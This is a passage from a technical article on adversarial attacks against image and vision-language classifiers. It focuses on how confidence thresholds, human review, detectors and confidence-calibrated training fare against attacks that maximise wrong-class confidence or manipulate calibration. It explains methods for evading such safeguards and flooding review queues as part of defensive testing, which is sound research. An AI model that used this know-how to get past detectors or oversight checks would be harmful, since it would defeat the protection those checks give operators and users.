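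High thresholds also reject genuine matches. Gizmodo describes a slide from the police user's presentation in which a *correct* identification scored 96.03%, so a 99% threshold could have excluded it. With good photographs, the loss can be very small. AWS reports an evaluation by iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory, that used well-lit, unobstructed identity photographs and a threshold of 95. Even in the demographic group with the lowest match rate, the system matched 99.97185% of genuine pairs and rejected about one in 3,550. In the group with the highest false-match rate, it accepted about 1.2 in a million pairs of different people. These rates are for ordinary people and unaltered photographs, so they don't measure how often someone who deliberately alters an image would succeed.

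### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A system can also send its doubtful outputs to human reviewers. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe an image moderation setup in which the customer sets a confidence threshold and only predictions below it are reviewed. AWS suggests adjusting the threshold to balance accuracy against cost.

Under this rule, an error made with 55% confidence goes to a reviewer and one made with 99% does not, so the attacker, like the impostor, needs a high-confidence error. Because an adversarial image can look almost unchanged to a person, the reviewer will usually label it correctly. Referral is therefore one of the stronger defences against minimal-perturbation attacks on ordinary photographs. It is weaker for faces, because people are not especially good at matching strangers. AWS cites a NIST study in which even older face-recognition systems could outperform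 humans.

The FAQs also give the option of reviewing a random percentage of predictions, regardless of confidence. With a 5% sample, a reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 adversarial images. Random review therefore gives some protection against the confident errors that a threshold misses, although most images still go unreviewed.

Similar businesses differ in whether anyone reviews the outputs. Unlike the bank whose employee double-checked credit decisions, Aella Credit, a West African financial company, verifies identities "without any human intervention", according to AWS. AWS also considers review unnecessary when an employee presents a badge and Rekognition matches the face at 99%. An attacker would then need a badge as well as an adversarial image, so the harm from a face-matching error depends partly on how hard badges are to steal.

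### Combining outputs over time

A vehicle's camera captures the same road sign in many frames, and the system can combine the results before acting. Suppose nine frames give "stop" a probability of 99%, and in the tenth frame an attack has lowered it to 49%, just enough for another class to rank first. The average for "stop" is still 94%, so one uncertain error among clean frames barely changes the combined result.

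The outcome is different if the error recurs, as it might with a sticker on the sign. How different depends on the way the system combines its outputs:

- If it averages probabilities, 20 frames that each give the wrong class 55% produce an average of 55%. The error wins, but it remains doubtful, and a threshold could still stop it.
- If it treats each frame as independent evidence and adds the logit gaps, each frame contributes 0.20. Twenty frames add up to 4.0, which corresponds to 98% for the wrong class.
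- If it takes a majority vote over five frames, and the attack fools each frame independently 30% of the time, the wrong class wins 16% of the votes. At 70% per frame it wins 84%.

Adding the gaps can therefore turn a series of low-confidence errors into a single high-confidence error. This method assumes that the frames are independent, but errors caused by the same sticker are not. Voting helps if an attack usually fails, but makes things worse if it usually works. Results on single frames don't show how an attack affects the combined output, so a tester needs to attack the whole sequence and record that output.

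### When abstention is the harm

Declining to act is not always safe. It can lock a customer out of their account, make a reviewer spend the afternoon checking harmless images, or stop a vehicle in moving traffic because it cannot recognize a sign.

A simple cost model makes the trade-off explicit. Let a wrong action cost $C_w$ and an abstention cost $C_a$, and let a correct action cost nothing. If the confidence $p$ is well calibrated, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_w$, so the system should act only when

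$$p \ge 1 - \frac{C_a}{C_w}$$

If acting on an error costs 100 and abstaining costs 10, the threshold is 90%. In the previous section's invented example, an attack on 1,000 images produced 800 errors, 60 of them with at least 90% confidence. Acting on all 800 would cost 80,000. With the threshold, the system acts on the 60 confident errors, which costs 6,000, and abstains on the other 740, which costs 7,400, for a total of 13,400.

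The threshold removes five sixths of the damage in this example, but more than half of what remains comes from abstentions. The total also leaves out the 200 images on which the attack failed, some of which may have dropped below 90% confidence while keeping the correct label. Even without an attacker, the 15% of correct predictions that fall below the threshold cause damage of 1,500. These amounts hardly matter if abstaining does almost no harm, but the threshold achieves very little if a stopped vehicle is almost as dangerous as a misread sign.

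An operator who raises the threshold to keep impostors out also makes it easier for an attacker to get genuine users refused. At a threshold of 0.9, a genuine user who scores 0.99 is refused if the attacker reduces their logit gap by only 2.40. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the impostor's task 11% harder and this sabotage 31% easier. The practical risk of sabotage depends on whether real attackers have both a way to alter the genuine user's image and a reason to do it.

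Human review has a similar weakness. Meyer reports that 1% to 5% of a SpamBayes user's messages are typically classified as unsure, and argues that people are willing to look through that folder because it is much smaller than the spam folder. Someone who gets 1,000 messages a day would have 10 to 50 to check. If spammers push another 200 into the folder, it loses the small size that made people willing to check it, even though the filter has classified none of the added messages as genuine.

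### Calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues studied attacks that change only the confidence. In their underconfidence attack, the predicted class $k$ has to stay the same, and the attacker looks for a change within the budget that minimises its lead over the strongest rival:

$$\min_\delta \left( p_k(x+\delta) - \max_{j \ne k} p_j(x+\delta) \right)$$

The search stops when the lead falls below one percentage point. Like a minimal-perturbation attack, the underconfidence attack ends near the decision boundary, but it stays on the original side. The black-box version proposes a change, queries the classifier, and keeps the change only if the lead shrinks and the label stays the same. It therefore needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels.

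Of the three other designs, an overconfidence attack pushes confidence in the predicted class towards 100%. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones. A random confidence attack picks a target confidence for each image at random, which makes the confidences look less extreme but leaves them nearly meaningless.

The underconfidence attack worked on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer (ViT). One of the datasets consisted of German road signs:

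| Network and images | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | ECE before | ECE after | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 43 |
| ResNet-50, road signs | 98.0% | 59.1% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 103 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 88.2% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 57.2% | 62 |
| ViT, road signs | 92.2% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 45.9% | 88 |

The attack keeps every label, so every network's accuracy stayed the same, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. But the mean confidences imply a good deal of forced abstention. The mean was 98.0% before the attack, so at most 20% of the road signs can have been below 90% confidence. It was 59.1% afterwards, so at least 34% must have been below that level. The true increase is probably much larger than these limits require.

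Obadinma and colleagues consider overconfidence attacks less damaging to accurate models, which is true by the usual measure, calibration error, but these attacks can still weaken a system's protection against mistakes. On the road signs, ResNet-50's mean confidence rose to 99.8% and its ECE only to 2.9%. The network was still wrong about 2.8% of the signs, and its confidence in those errors must have averaged more than 90% for the overall mean to be that high. A system that relied on a 90% threshold to catch ordinary mistakes would have lost much of that protection, a loss the calibration error barely reflects.

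Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it, so an attacker who only wants the system to hesitate has the easier job. For road signs that started near 90% on ResNet-50, a drop of ten percentage points took a median of 8 queries and a rise of about ten points took 63. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the figures were 9 and 884. Part of the difference comes from measuring confidence in percentage points. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% takes a logit change of 0.81, but going from 90% to 99% takes 2.40, and 100% is out of reach. Starting from 80%, the logit changes are closer (0.81 for ten points up and 0.54 for ten points down), and the gap on the road signs shrank to 6 queries for the drop and 13 for the rise.

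The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector separated ordinary black-box attacks on the road signs from clean images with an AUROC of 0.991. This fell to 0.830 for underconfidence attacks and to 0.504, about chance, for overconfidence attacks. The decline was much smaller for the white-box versions on the same images, with AUROCs of 0.948 for underconfidence attacks and 0.990 for overconfidence attacks.

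Obadinma and colleagues describe the attacks as highly successful at an ε of 0.05 or lower. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13/255, so the perturbations were not necessarily tiny. The results show that confidence is easy to manipulate within a fixed budget, but they don't give the smallest change that would push a particular image's confidence below a given threshold.

Temperature scaling offered almost no protection. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ResNet-50's clean ECE to 3.4%, but the maximum miscalibration attack raised it to 64.3%. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed as a defense, gave the best overall results. It moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range, and it limited the ECE after the same attack to 21.8%.

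Compression scaling works because an accurate classifier is usually right, so low confidence under this kind of attack is usually misplaced. Against a minimal-perturbation attack that does flip the label, the same adjustment would be a mistake, because it would raise the confidence of an error from, say, 51% to a much higher value, possibly above the system's threshold. The operator has to know which kind of attack to expect before choosing the defence, but an attacker can use either.

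Confidence affects people's judgments as well as threshold-based decisions. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on a system when it reported high confidence, and trusted it less after a few confidently wrong answers. A reviewer who sees the classifier's confidence beside each case may therefore be open to the same manipulation.

### How wrong is the wrong class?

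So far every wrong label has counted the same, but mistaking one breed of dog for another is rarely as serious as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong classes networks assign to adversarial images. They took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, attacked them with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner method, and kept the 289,244 adversarial examples that also fooled a network other than the one attacked.

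Most of these errors were confusions the network was already prone to, since 71.1% landed in one of the top five classes it had predicted for the clean image. The correct class ranks first, so those errors fell into only four of the 999 wrong classes for each image. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly, about 0.4% would have landed there.

ImageNet's class hierarchy gives a second view of the same errors:

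| Original image | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected if wrong labels were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Fungus | 7 | 23.6% | 0.6% |
| Weapon | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% |

ImageNet contains an unusual number of dog breeds, which helps explain the high figure for dogs, since Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups naturally retain more of their errors. Relative to the even spread in the last column, errors on weapons stay within their group more than errors on dogs do. Even so, 83.6% of the errors on images of weapons assigned the image to a class outside the weapons group, and these are the errors that matter for a system that screens for weapons.

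Confusing similar classes can also be harmful. If an app labels a poisonous mushroom as an edible one, the user might eat it, whereas the label "teapot" would be obviously wrong. The 23.6% of fungus errors that stayed within the group could include the most harmful in the dataset. Ozbulak and colleagues call such errors "plausible misclassifications" and question whether they deserve the same weight as a lethal mistake by a self-driving car. Their doubt seems right for dog breeds, but the weight an error deserves depends on what the classifier is used for.

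The study also has limits as evidence about minimal-perturbation attacks:

- The changes were large. The PGD budget was 38/255, nearly five times the 8/255 common in the tests described earlier, and the Carlini-Wagner attack used a κ of 20. Ozbulak and colleagues chose the PGD budget in order to get many examples that transferred.
- They counted any wrong label that another network gave, whether or not it was the one the attack had aimed for. The 71.1% therefore places no limit on what a targeted attack could do.
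- The same photograph can appear many times. There are about 15 adversarial examples per source image on average, and about 21 per image of a dog, so photographs that are easy to attack have more influence on the totals.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. In the text, the number of examples in the top five is 215,717, or approximately 71%, but 215,717 is 74.6% of 289,244. The separate results for the two attacks, 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner, combine to 71.1%, so the percentage looks more trustworthy than the count.

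For the smallest untargeted change, one would expect at least as much clustering, because the nearest decision boundary often belongs to a class that the network already finds plausible. That is an inference from geometry, and these data do not test it. A tester can find out for a particular system by assigning a cost to each combination of true class and resulting action, and averaging over the attacked inputs:

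$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\bigl(y_i,\, a(x_i')\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class, $x_i'$ the altered input and $a$ the action the system takes, which may be to abstain. Confusing two dog breeds does no harm if the system treats all dogs alike. A spam message does its full harm if the filter delivers it, even if the filter still labels it spam.

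## Testing a rule that rejects uncertain predictions

A rule that abstains whenever confidence is below a threshold can reject too many genuine inputs or accept errors that an attacker has caused. A test has to measure both failures, because a useless rule that rejects every input would still accept no errors.

### Clean success and failure under attack

Suppose there are $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. The clean success rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly:

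$$A(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}(x_i)=y_i,\ \hat{p}(x_i)\ge\tau\right)$$

The failure rate is the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into accepted errors:

$$F(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathbb{I}\left(\hat{y}(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i,\ \hat{p}(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau\right)$$

The maximum covers every change within the budget, so a real attack can only give a lower bound on $F(\tau)$. $N$ includes the inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. An attacker can leave such an input alone or raise the classifier's confidence in its mistake. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes a calibration attack. With the attack at its strongest, about 20% of the most confident predictions of EfficientNet, an image network, were wrong.

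The curve has one point for each threshold, with the failure rate on the horizontal axis and the clean success rate on the vertical axis. A threshold of zero gives the point at the top right. Raising the threshold moves the point down and to the left. The better of two rules has the curve further towards the upper left.

The invented example from the section on distributions can supply some points. A ten-class network labelled 1,000 clean images correctly, and a minimal-perturbation attack found an error within the budget for 800 of them. Now suppose a second attack uses the whole budget to make the same 800 errors as confident as possible:

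| Threshold | Clean success rate | Failure rate, minimal-perturbation attack | Failure rate, maximum-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.5% | 60% | 79% |
| 75% | 94% | 14% | 74% |
| 90% | 85% | 6% | 68% |
| 99% | 64% | 1.5% | 55% |

Suppose a system with the 90% threshold receives 10,000 images, 100 of which an attacker has altered. It correctly accepts 8,415 of the 9,900 clean images and abstains on the other 1,485, whatever the attacker does to the altered ones. The threshold reduces the number of accepted adversarial errors from 80 to 6 if the attacker stops at the decision boundary, but only to 68 if the attacker uses the whole budget.

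The threshold has to be set on clean data, since nobody knows in advance what an attacker will send. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) set it so that the system accepts 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. If a network gets 900 of 1,000 held-out images right, at most nine of those 900 may fall below the threshold. They don't report AUROC, because it gives weight to thresholds that would reject too many clean images to be usable.

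### Why the smallest change flatters the rule

A minimal-perturbation attack solves the wrong problem for this test. It stops when the label flips, but a system with a threshold of 90% doesn't act on a wrong label at 51%. The attacker's real task is to find

$$d_\tau(x)=\min_\delta\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{k\ne y}\,p_k(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

For any threshold above 50%, the failure rate at budget ε is the share of inputs for which $d_\tau(x)$ is at most ε. So a search for the smallest change can test a rejection rule if it counts success as the system accepting a wrong label, rather than the label merely flipping. The extra distance beyond the label flip may be small. In the linear model used earlier, if an image has a clean logit gap of 10, the change needed to reach 90% confidence in the wrong class is only 22% larger than the change needed to flip the label.

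The usual attack for testing such a rule is the maximum-confidence attack, which Ian Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot proposed in 2018. For each wrong class $k$, it searches for the change within the budget that makes $p_k$ as large as possible, then keeps the most confident result. This takes nine searches per image with ten classes and 999 with a thousand.

According to the documentation of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, in its *attacks module*, the procedure gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying optimiser is optimal. The reason is short:

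1. Let $M$ be the highest probability that any change within the budget can give to any wrong class.
2. If $M$ is below τ, no accepted error exists for that input, whatever the attacker does.
3. If $M$ is at least τ, and τ is above one half, the wrong class has more than half of the probability. No other class can beat it, so the system accepts the wrong label.

The same altered image is therefore the best choice at every threshold above one half. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that someone attacking a single input does not need to know the defender's threshold, so keeping it secret does not protect against this attack.

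The argument fails for thresholds below 50%. Suppose one change to an image gives a wrong class 45% confidence and the true class 50%, while another gives the wrong class 40% and the true class 35%. The maximum-confidence attack keeps the first image, which the classifier still labels correctly, even though the second would have been an accepted error at a threshold of 38%. This matters mostly for classifiers with many classes, where an operator might sensibly act on a confidence below 50%.

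The condition about the optimiser is harder to meet. For a linear softmax classifier, $\log p_k$ is a concave function of the input, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, so a search that ends at 80% confidence does not show that 95% was unreachable.

### Handwritten digits are too easy

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot found that simple defences could do well on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, but not on CIFAR. One plausible explanation is that the digits are almost pure black and white. With a budget of 0.3, an attack can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower a white one no further than 0.7, so a network that in effect rounds each pixel at 0.5 would undo the attack. CIFAR's colour photographs use the whole range of brightness, so rounding them would destroy much of the picture.

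Stutz and colleagues found the same contrast a year later. They let adversarially trained networks reject uncertain predictions, then attacked them with several methods, including ones that maximise confidence. The attacks could turn about 2% of the accepted MNIST digits into errors at a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 63% of the CIFAR-10 photographs at 0.03. On MNIST, the figure rose to 100% at a budget of 0.4, which had not been used in training. Good results on MNIST alone are therefore weak evidence that a rejection rule works.

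### Keeping the best attack for each image

Reporting the highest error rate among several attacks can still understate the danger. In Goodfellow's example with two images and two attacks, each attack fools the classifier on a different image, so each has a 50% error rate, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image fools it on both. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each work on a different image, the reported worst case would be $1/n$ and the true one 100%.

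He recommends "attack bundling", which keeps the best result for each image before computing any average. For a rule with a confidence threshold, the best result is the wrong label with the highest confidence. Knowing the threshold still helps an attacker with many images and limited computing time, because the attacker can tell which images need no further work.

Goodfellow bundled a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack and random noise, and tested the bundle on an MNIST network. It was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone, and repeating the searches from several starting points added more strength. He argues that a paper defending a method should plot only the curve for the strongest attack, because showing many curves for weaker attacks gives a misleading impression of strength.

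Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many versions before committing to one. A service can make this harder by banning suspicious accounts, but an attacker with their own copy of the model can test versions privately.

### SafetyNet: two checks that cover for each other

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) combined a confidence rule with a separate detector of adversarial examples. The detector rounds each activation in a late layer of the network to one of two or four levels and compares the resulting pattern with stored examples. The rounding is meant to deny an attacker a usable gradient.

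The researchers noticed that when the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label, the adversarial example tended to produce more abnormal patterns, which made it easier to detect. Examples from DeepFool, which changes an image just enough to flip the label, were sometimes hard to detect. DeepFool found undetected examples more easily when there were more classes, but it became much weaker when the researchers required the new label to be outside the classifier's original top five.

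This finding is evidence against treating attacks that stay close to the decision boundary as weak. If a system looks for abnormal inputs and ignores confidence, the smallest change may be the best attack on it. The limits on logits described earlier are vulnerable in the same way.

SafetyNet proposes rejecting any prediction whose second-highest probability is more than a fixed fraction of the highest. On CIFAR-10 the fraction was 0.25, so the top class had to be at least four times as probable as the runner-up. This requires a logit gap of at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

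The researchers then attacked the classifier and the detector together and measured how many of the resulting examples the ratio rule rejected. They repeated this with an older detector, a small network that reads the activations without rounding them. It rejected 7.2% of clean images, whose mean confidence was 95.5%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence with SafetyNet's detector | Rejected by the ratio rule | Mean confidence with the older detector | Rejected by the ratio rule |
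|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 74.0% | 43.6% | 95.7% | 4.0% |
| L2 | 69.4% | 54.0% | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 74.7% | 45.5% | 79.2% | 37.7% |
| DeepFool | 73.7% | 63.2% | 73.7% | 63.2% |

With the older detector, the ratio rule rejected a smaller share of the L0 and L2 examples than of clean images. The attacker could get past that detector with examples that the classifier labeled with high confidence, so the rule was nearly useless. Evading SafetyNet's detector seems to have lowered the classifier's confidence, and the rule rejected about half of the examples that got past the detector.

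How much to trust the better columns depends on why the attacks failed. There may have been no confident, undetected example to find, or the search may have had no gradient to follow. These are hard to tell apart when a detector is designed to hide its gradient. Such detectors have a discouraging record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the defences failed even against an attacker who didn't know which one was in use.

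### Training a network to be unsure

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to give the right label, with high confidence, to every image altered within a set limit. Stutz and colleagues argue that this behavior is hard to extend to larger changes, because training doesn't specify what the network should do just beyond the limit. They propose confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original, in the hope that it will stay unsure at distances beyond those used in training.

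Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack maximises the confidence of any wrong class, and the network learns to output a mixture of the true label and a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y}=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

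Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the true class, and ρ, which the researchers set to 10, controls how fast the target becomes less certain as the alteration grows. With ten classes, an image altered by a tenth of the budget has λ = 0.35 and a target of about 41% for the true class. At half the budget, λ is 0.001, so the target is practically 10% for every class.

The test sets the confidence threshold using only clean images. For CCAT, the threshold was about 0.6 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The test then runs seven attacks with up to 50 random starts each, including versions of PGD and several black-box attacks that maximise confidence directly. It counts only the most confident adversarial example for each image.

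That last step made a large difference for CCAT. On SVHN, the best run against it caused errors in 23.6% of cases and the second best in only 13.7%, but the combined worst case was 39.1%. For a network with ordinary adversarial training, one run got 52.1% and the combination 56.0%. Someone who ran one good attack on each network would have put CCAT's error rate at less than half of the other's, when it was about 70% of it. CCAT was harder to attack, which is partly a strength but also makes a quick test of it less reliable.

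The researchers also had to change PGD to make it work. Their version takes a step only if it raises the wrong class's confidence, and otherwise shortens the next step. It needed up to 1,000 steps against CCAT, while 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training.

All three networks in the table below may reject uncertain images. Only the budget in the first row occurred in training.

| Attack | SVHN: ordinary | SVHN: adversarially trained | SVHN: CCAT | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: adversarially trained | CIFAR-10: CCAT |
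|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 100% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 83.7% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

These percentages differ slightly from the failure rate $F(\tau)$ because Stutz and colleagues divide the number of accepted errors by the number of images the attacker can get accepted, rather than by $N$. The two denominators are close because the attacker may leave an image unaltered and the system accepts 99% of the clean images it labels correctly. For CCAT on CIFAR-10, dividing by $N$ would lower the percentages by at most about a ninth.

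The columns for ordinary networks give the strongest evidence here against the handling premise, the claim that systems deal safely with low-confidence outputs. A threshold on an ordinary network's confidence stopped almost no attacks at these budgets, except when the attacker could change only ten pixels. For the trained networks, stricter thresholds that accepted only 98% or 95% of the correctly classified clean images improved the results slightly but rejected many more genuine images.

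CCAT generalised much better than ordinary adversarial training to kinds of change it had not been trained on, and its clean error on CIFAR-10 before any rejection was 10.1%, against 16.6%. However, attacks within the perturbation budget used in its training could still turn two thirds of the accepted CIFAR-10 images into errors. Two other adversarially trained networks had lower error rates at that budget, 43.5% and 45.1%, but did worse than CCAT against the L2 and L1 attacks. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the better of the two, which was much larger than their network, may have done better because of its size and because it was trained only on adversarial images.

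They also tried two published detectors, which failed on 94% and 99% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.03, even though the attacks targeted only the classifier and had not been adapted to the detectors.

### Is rejecting easier than classifying?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to notice that something is wrong with an image than to recover the right label. With unlimited computing time, the advantage is at most a factor of two in perturbation distance.

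His definition of a detector covers any classifier that can abstain, so it includes a confidence threshold. The detector is robust on an input $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ itself correctly, and either labels correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always returns a label. For an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, it works as follows:

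- If the detector returns a label for $\hat{x}$, return that label.
- If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search everything within ε/2 of it for a point that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point. If there is none, guess.

The claim is that this classifier is right whenever the attacker has moved $x$ by at most ε/2. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance ε, and the attacker sends $\hat{x}$, at most ε/2 away.
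2. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within ε.
3. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because the original $x$ is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it.
4. Whatever point the search finds is at most ε/2 from $\hat{x}$, which is at most ε/2 from $x$. By the triangle inequality it is within ε of $x$. The detector accepts it, so its label is right.

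A detector robust on 90% of images at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier robust on at least 90% at 4/255. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

There is no known way to search every candidate image near an input efficiently when the detector is a deep network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and within a distance of 4/255 each can take up to nine levels, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ candidates. A related method that takes less computation looks near an input for the point where an adversarially trained model is most confident, and returns the model's label there. This depends on training having made the model more confident in right labels than in wrong ones throughout the neighbourhood. The ordinary networks in the 2026 tests were more confident on attacked images than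 on clean ones, so with them such a search might well lead away from the right answer.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, build a detector that rejects any input with a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose this detector accepted an image that had been altered by at most ε and given a wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of that image would then have the same wrong label, including the point halfway back to the original. But the classifier is assumed to label that halfway point correctly, so the detector must reject the altered image. The detector lowers clean accuracy because it also rejects genuine images that lie close to a boundary.

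Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than anyone has built, the results are probably wrong. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he subtracted their sum from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 5% clean error, miss up to 19% of attacks and reject up to 20% of clean images, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

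| Images and detection distance | Accuracy the detector claims | Best known classifier at half the distance (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the reported results implied a classifier much better than the best available, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. He argues that the results looked this strong mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, which took no account of the detector.

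CCAT's claim is believable by this check. Its error on CIFAR-10 is 52.2% at an L2 distance of 2. After allowing for the clean images CCAT rejects, that implies a classifier that is right on somewhat over 40% of images at a distance of 1. Tramèr's best classifiers were right on 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

Rejection rules could still work under the theorem. A detector could cover twice the distance of the best classifier, and the certified defences Tramèr compares, which come with a mathematical guarantee, very nearly do so. Their accuracy is 37% with rejection at 8/255 and 39% without it at 4/255. The theorem also allows a detector that implies only a classifier too slow to be practical. Tramèr replies that nobody yet knows how to turn unlimited computing time into robustness, and that current classifiers seem to be limited by their training data. This is a reason to doubt such a detector,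 but it doesn't prove one impossible. The argument also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a sticker or patch doesn't obey it.

Tramèr's definition counts every rejection of an altered image as a success for the defence, even where abstaining would do harm in a deployed system. The definition is also based on the worst case within ε, so a rule that fails this standard may still stop an attacker who has only a few queries and no access to the model.

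### Attacking the whole system

An adaptive test gives the attack everything that the defender uses. If the system combines a confidence threshold with a detector score $D$ that must not exceed a limit $t$, the attack has to satisfy both at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \max_{k\ne y}\ p_k(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\delta)\le t$$

Attacking the classifier first and then seeing which examples the detector happens to catch answers a different and easier question.

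A low failure rate for the defence may still only mean that the attack searched badly, and a few simple checks can reveal this. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image with a clear picture of something else, so the failure rate should approach 100%. Doubling the number of attack steps should barely change the failure rate. Attacks without gradients should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail. High-confidence adversarial examples made on a similar undefended model are also worth trying. A tester can deliberately weaken the defence so that accepted errors certainly exist, then see whether the attack finds them.

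Newer systems appear to have the same difficulties. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested an abstention rule for models that answer questions about images. The rule uses the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities, and the researchers set its threshold so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. They then attacked it with images designed to manipulate the model's output probabilities and, separately, with images aimed at the rule itself.

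At every threshold tested, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell under attack. In seven or eight of the twelve test settings, it fell below the accuracy from accepting every answer, so the rule was worse than no rule. The risk-coverage curve plots the share of wrong answers among those accepted against the share of questions answered. The average area under this curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack.

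*JevBreak* (2026) tested a confidence threshold of 0.85 on seven AI systems against attacks that tried to hijack their decisions, with more mixed results. On four of the systems, the attacker could steer only 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions to a wrong answer that stayed above the threshold. On two others the figure was about one in five, and on GLiNER2.5 it was nearly nine in ten. The median hijacked answer had a confidence between 0.61 and 0.75 on the systems where the threshold worked, and 0.99 on GLiNER2.5. The low rates are reassuring only if the attacks tried to raise confidence as well as change the answer.

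Even failed attacks lowered confidence below 0.85 for between 66% and 91% of the confident decisions they targeted, so an attacker who could not control the system's decisions could still flood its review queue.

Conformal prediction expresses doubt differently, by returning a set of labels instead of one. The operator calibrates the size of the set so that it contains the true label, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the calibration data and the new inputs to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. Inputs that an attacker has chosen and altered don't meet this condition, so the guarantee fails for the same reason that calibration on clean data does. A conformal method meant to withstand attack needs its own stated perturbation budget and its own adaptive test, in which the attacker tries to remove the true label from the set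 or make the set too large to be useful.

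## Checking whether the error survives outside the test

A laboratory attack usually passes the altered input straight to the classifier as an array of numbers in memory. Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to upload a file, hold a print up to a camera, or attack a model they have never seen. Each of these changes the input or the classifier slightly, which can be enough to undo the error if the altered input lies just past the decision boundary.

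### How much an error can lose

Call the wrong class's lead over the true class its surplus:

$$m = z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y$$

If the wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by $m$, any later change that reduces this lead by more than $m$ puts the true class back ahead. With two classes, $m$ is 0.2 for an error at 55% confidence and 4.6 for one at 99%.

The linear model used earlier shows how much damage a perturbation can take. Suppose the attacker moves the input $s$ times the smallest distance that flips the label, and a later step leaves a fraction $r$ of the perturbation's effect on the logits. The error survives if

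$$r\,s > 1$$

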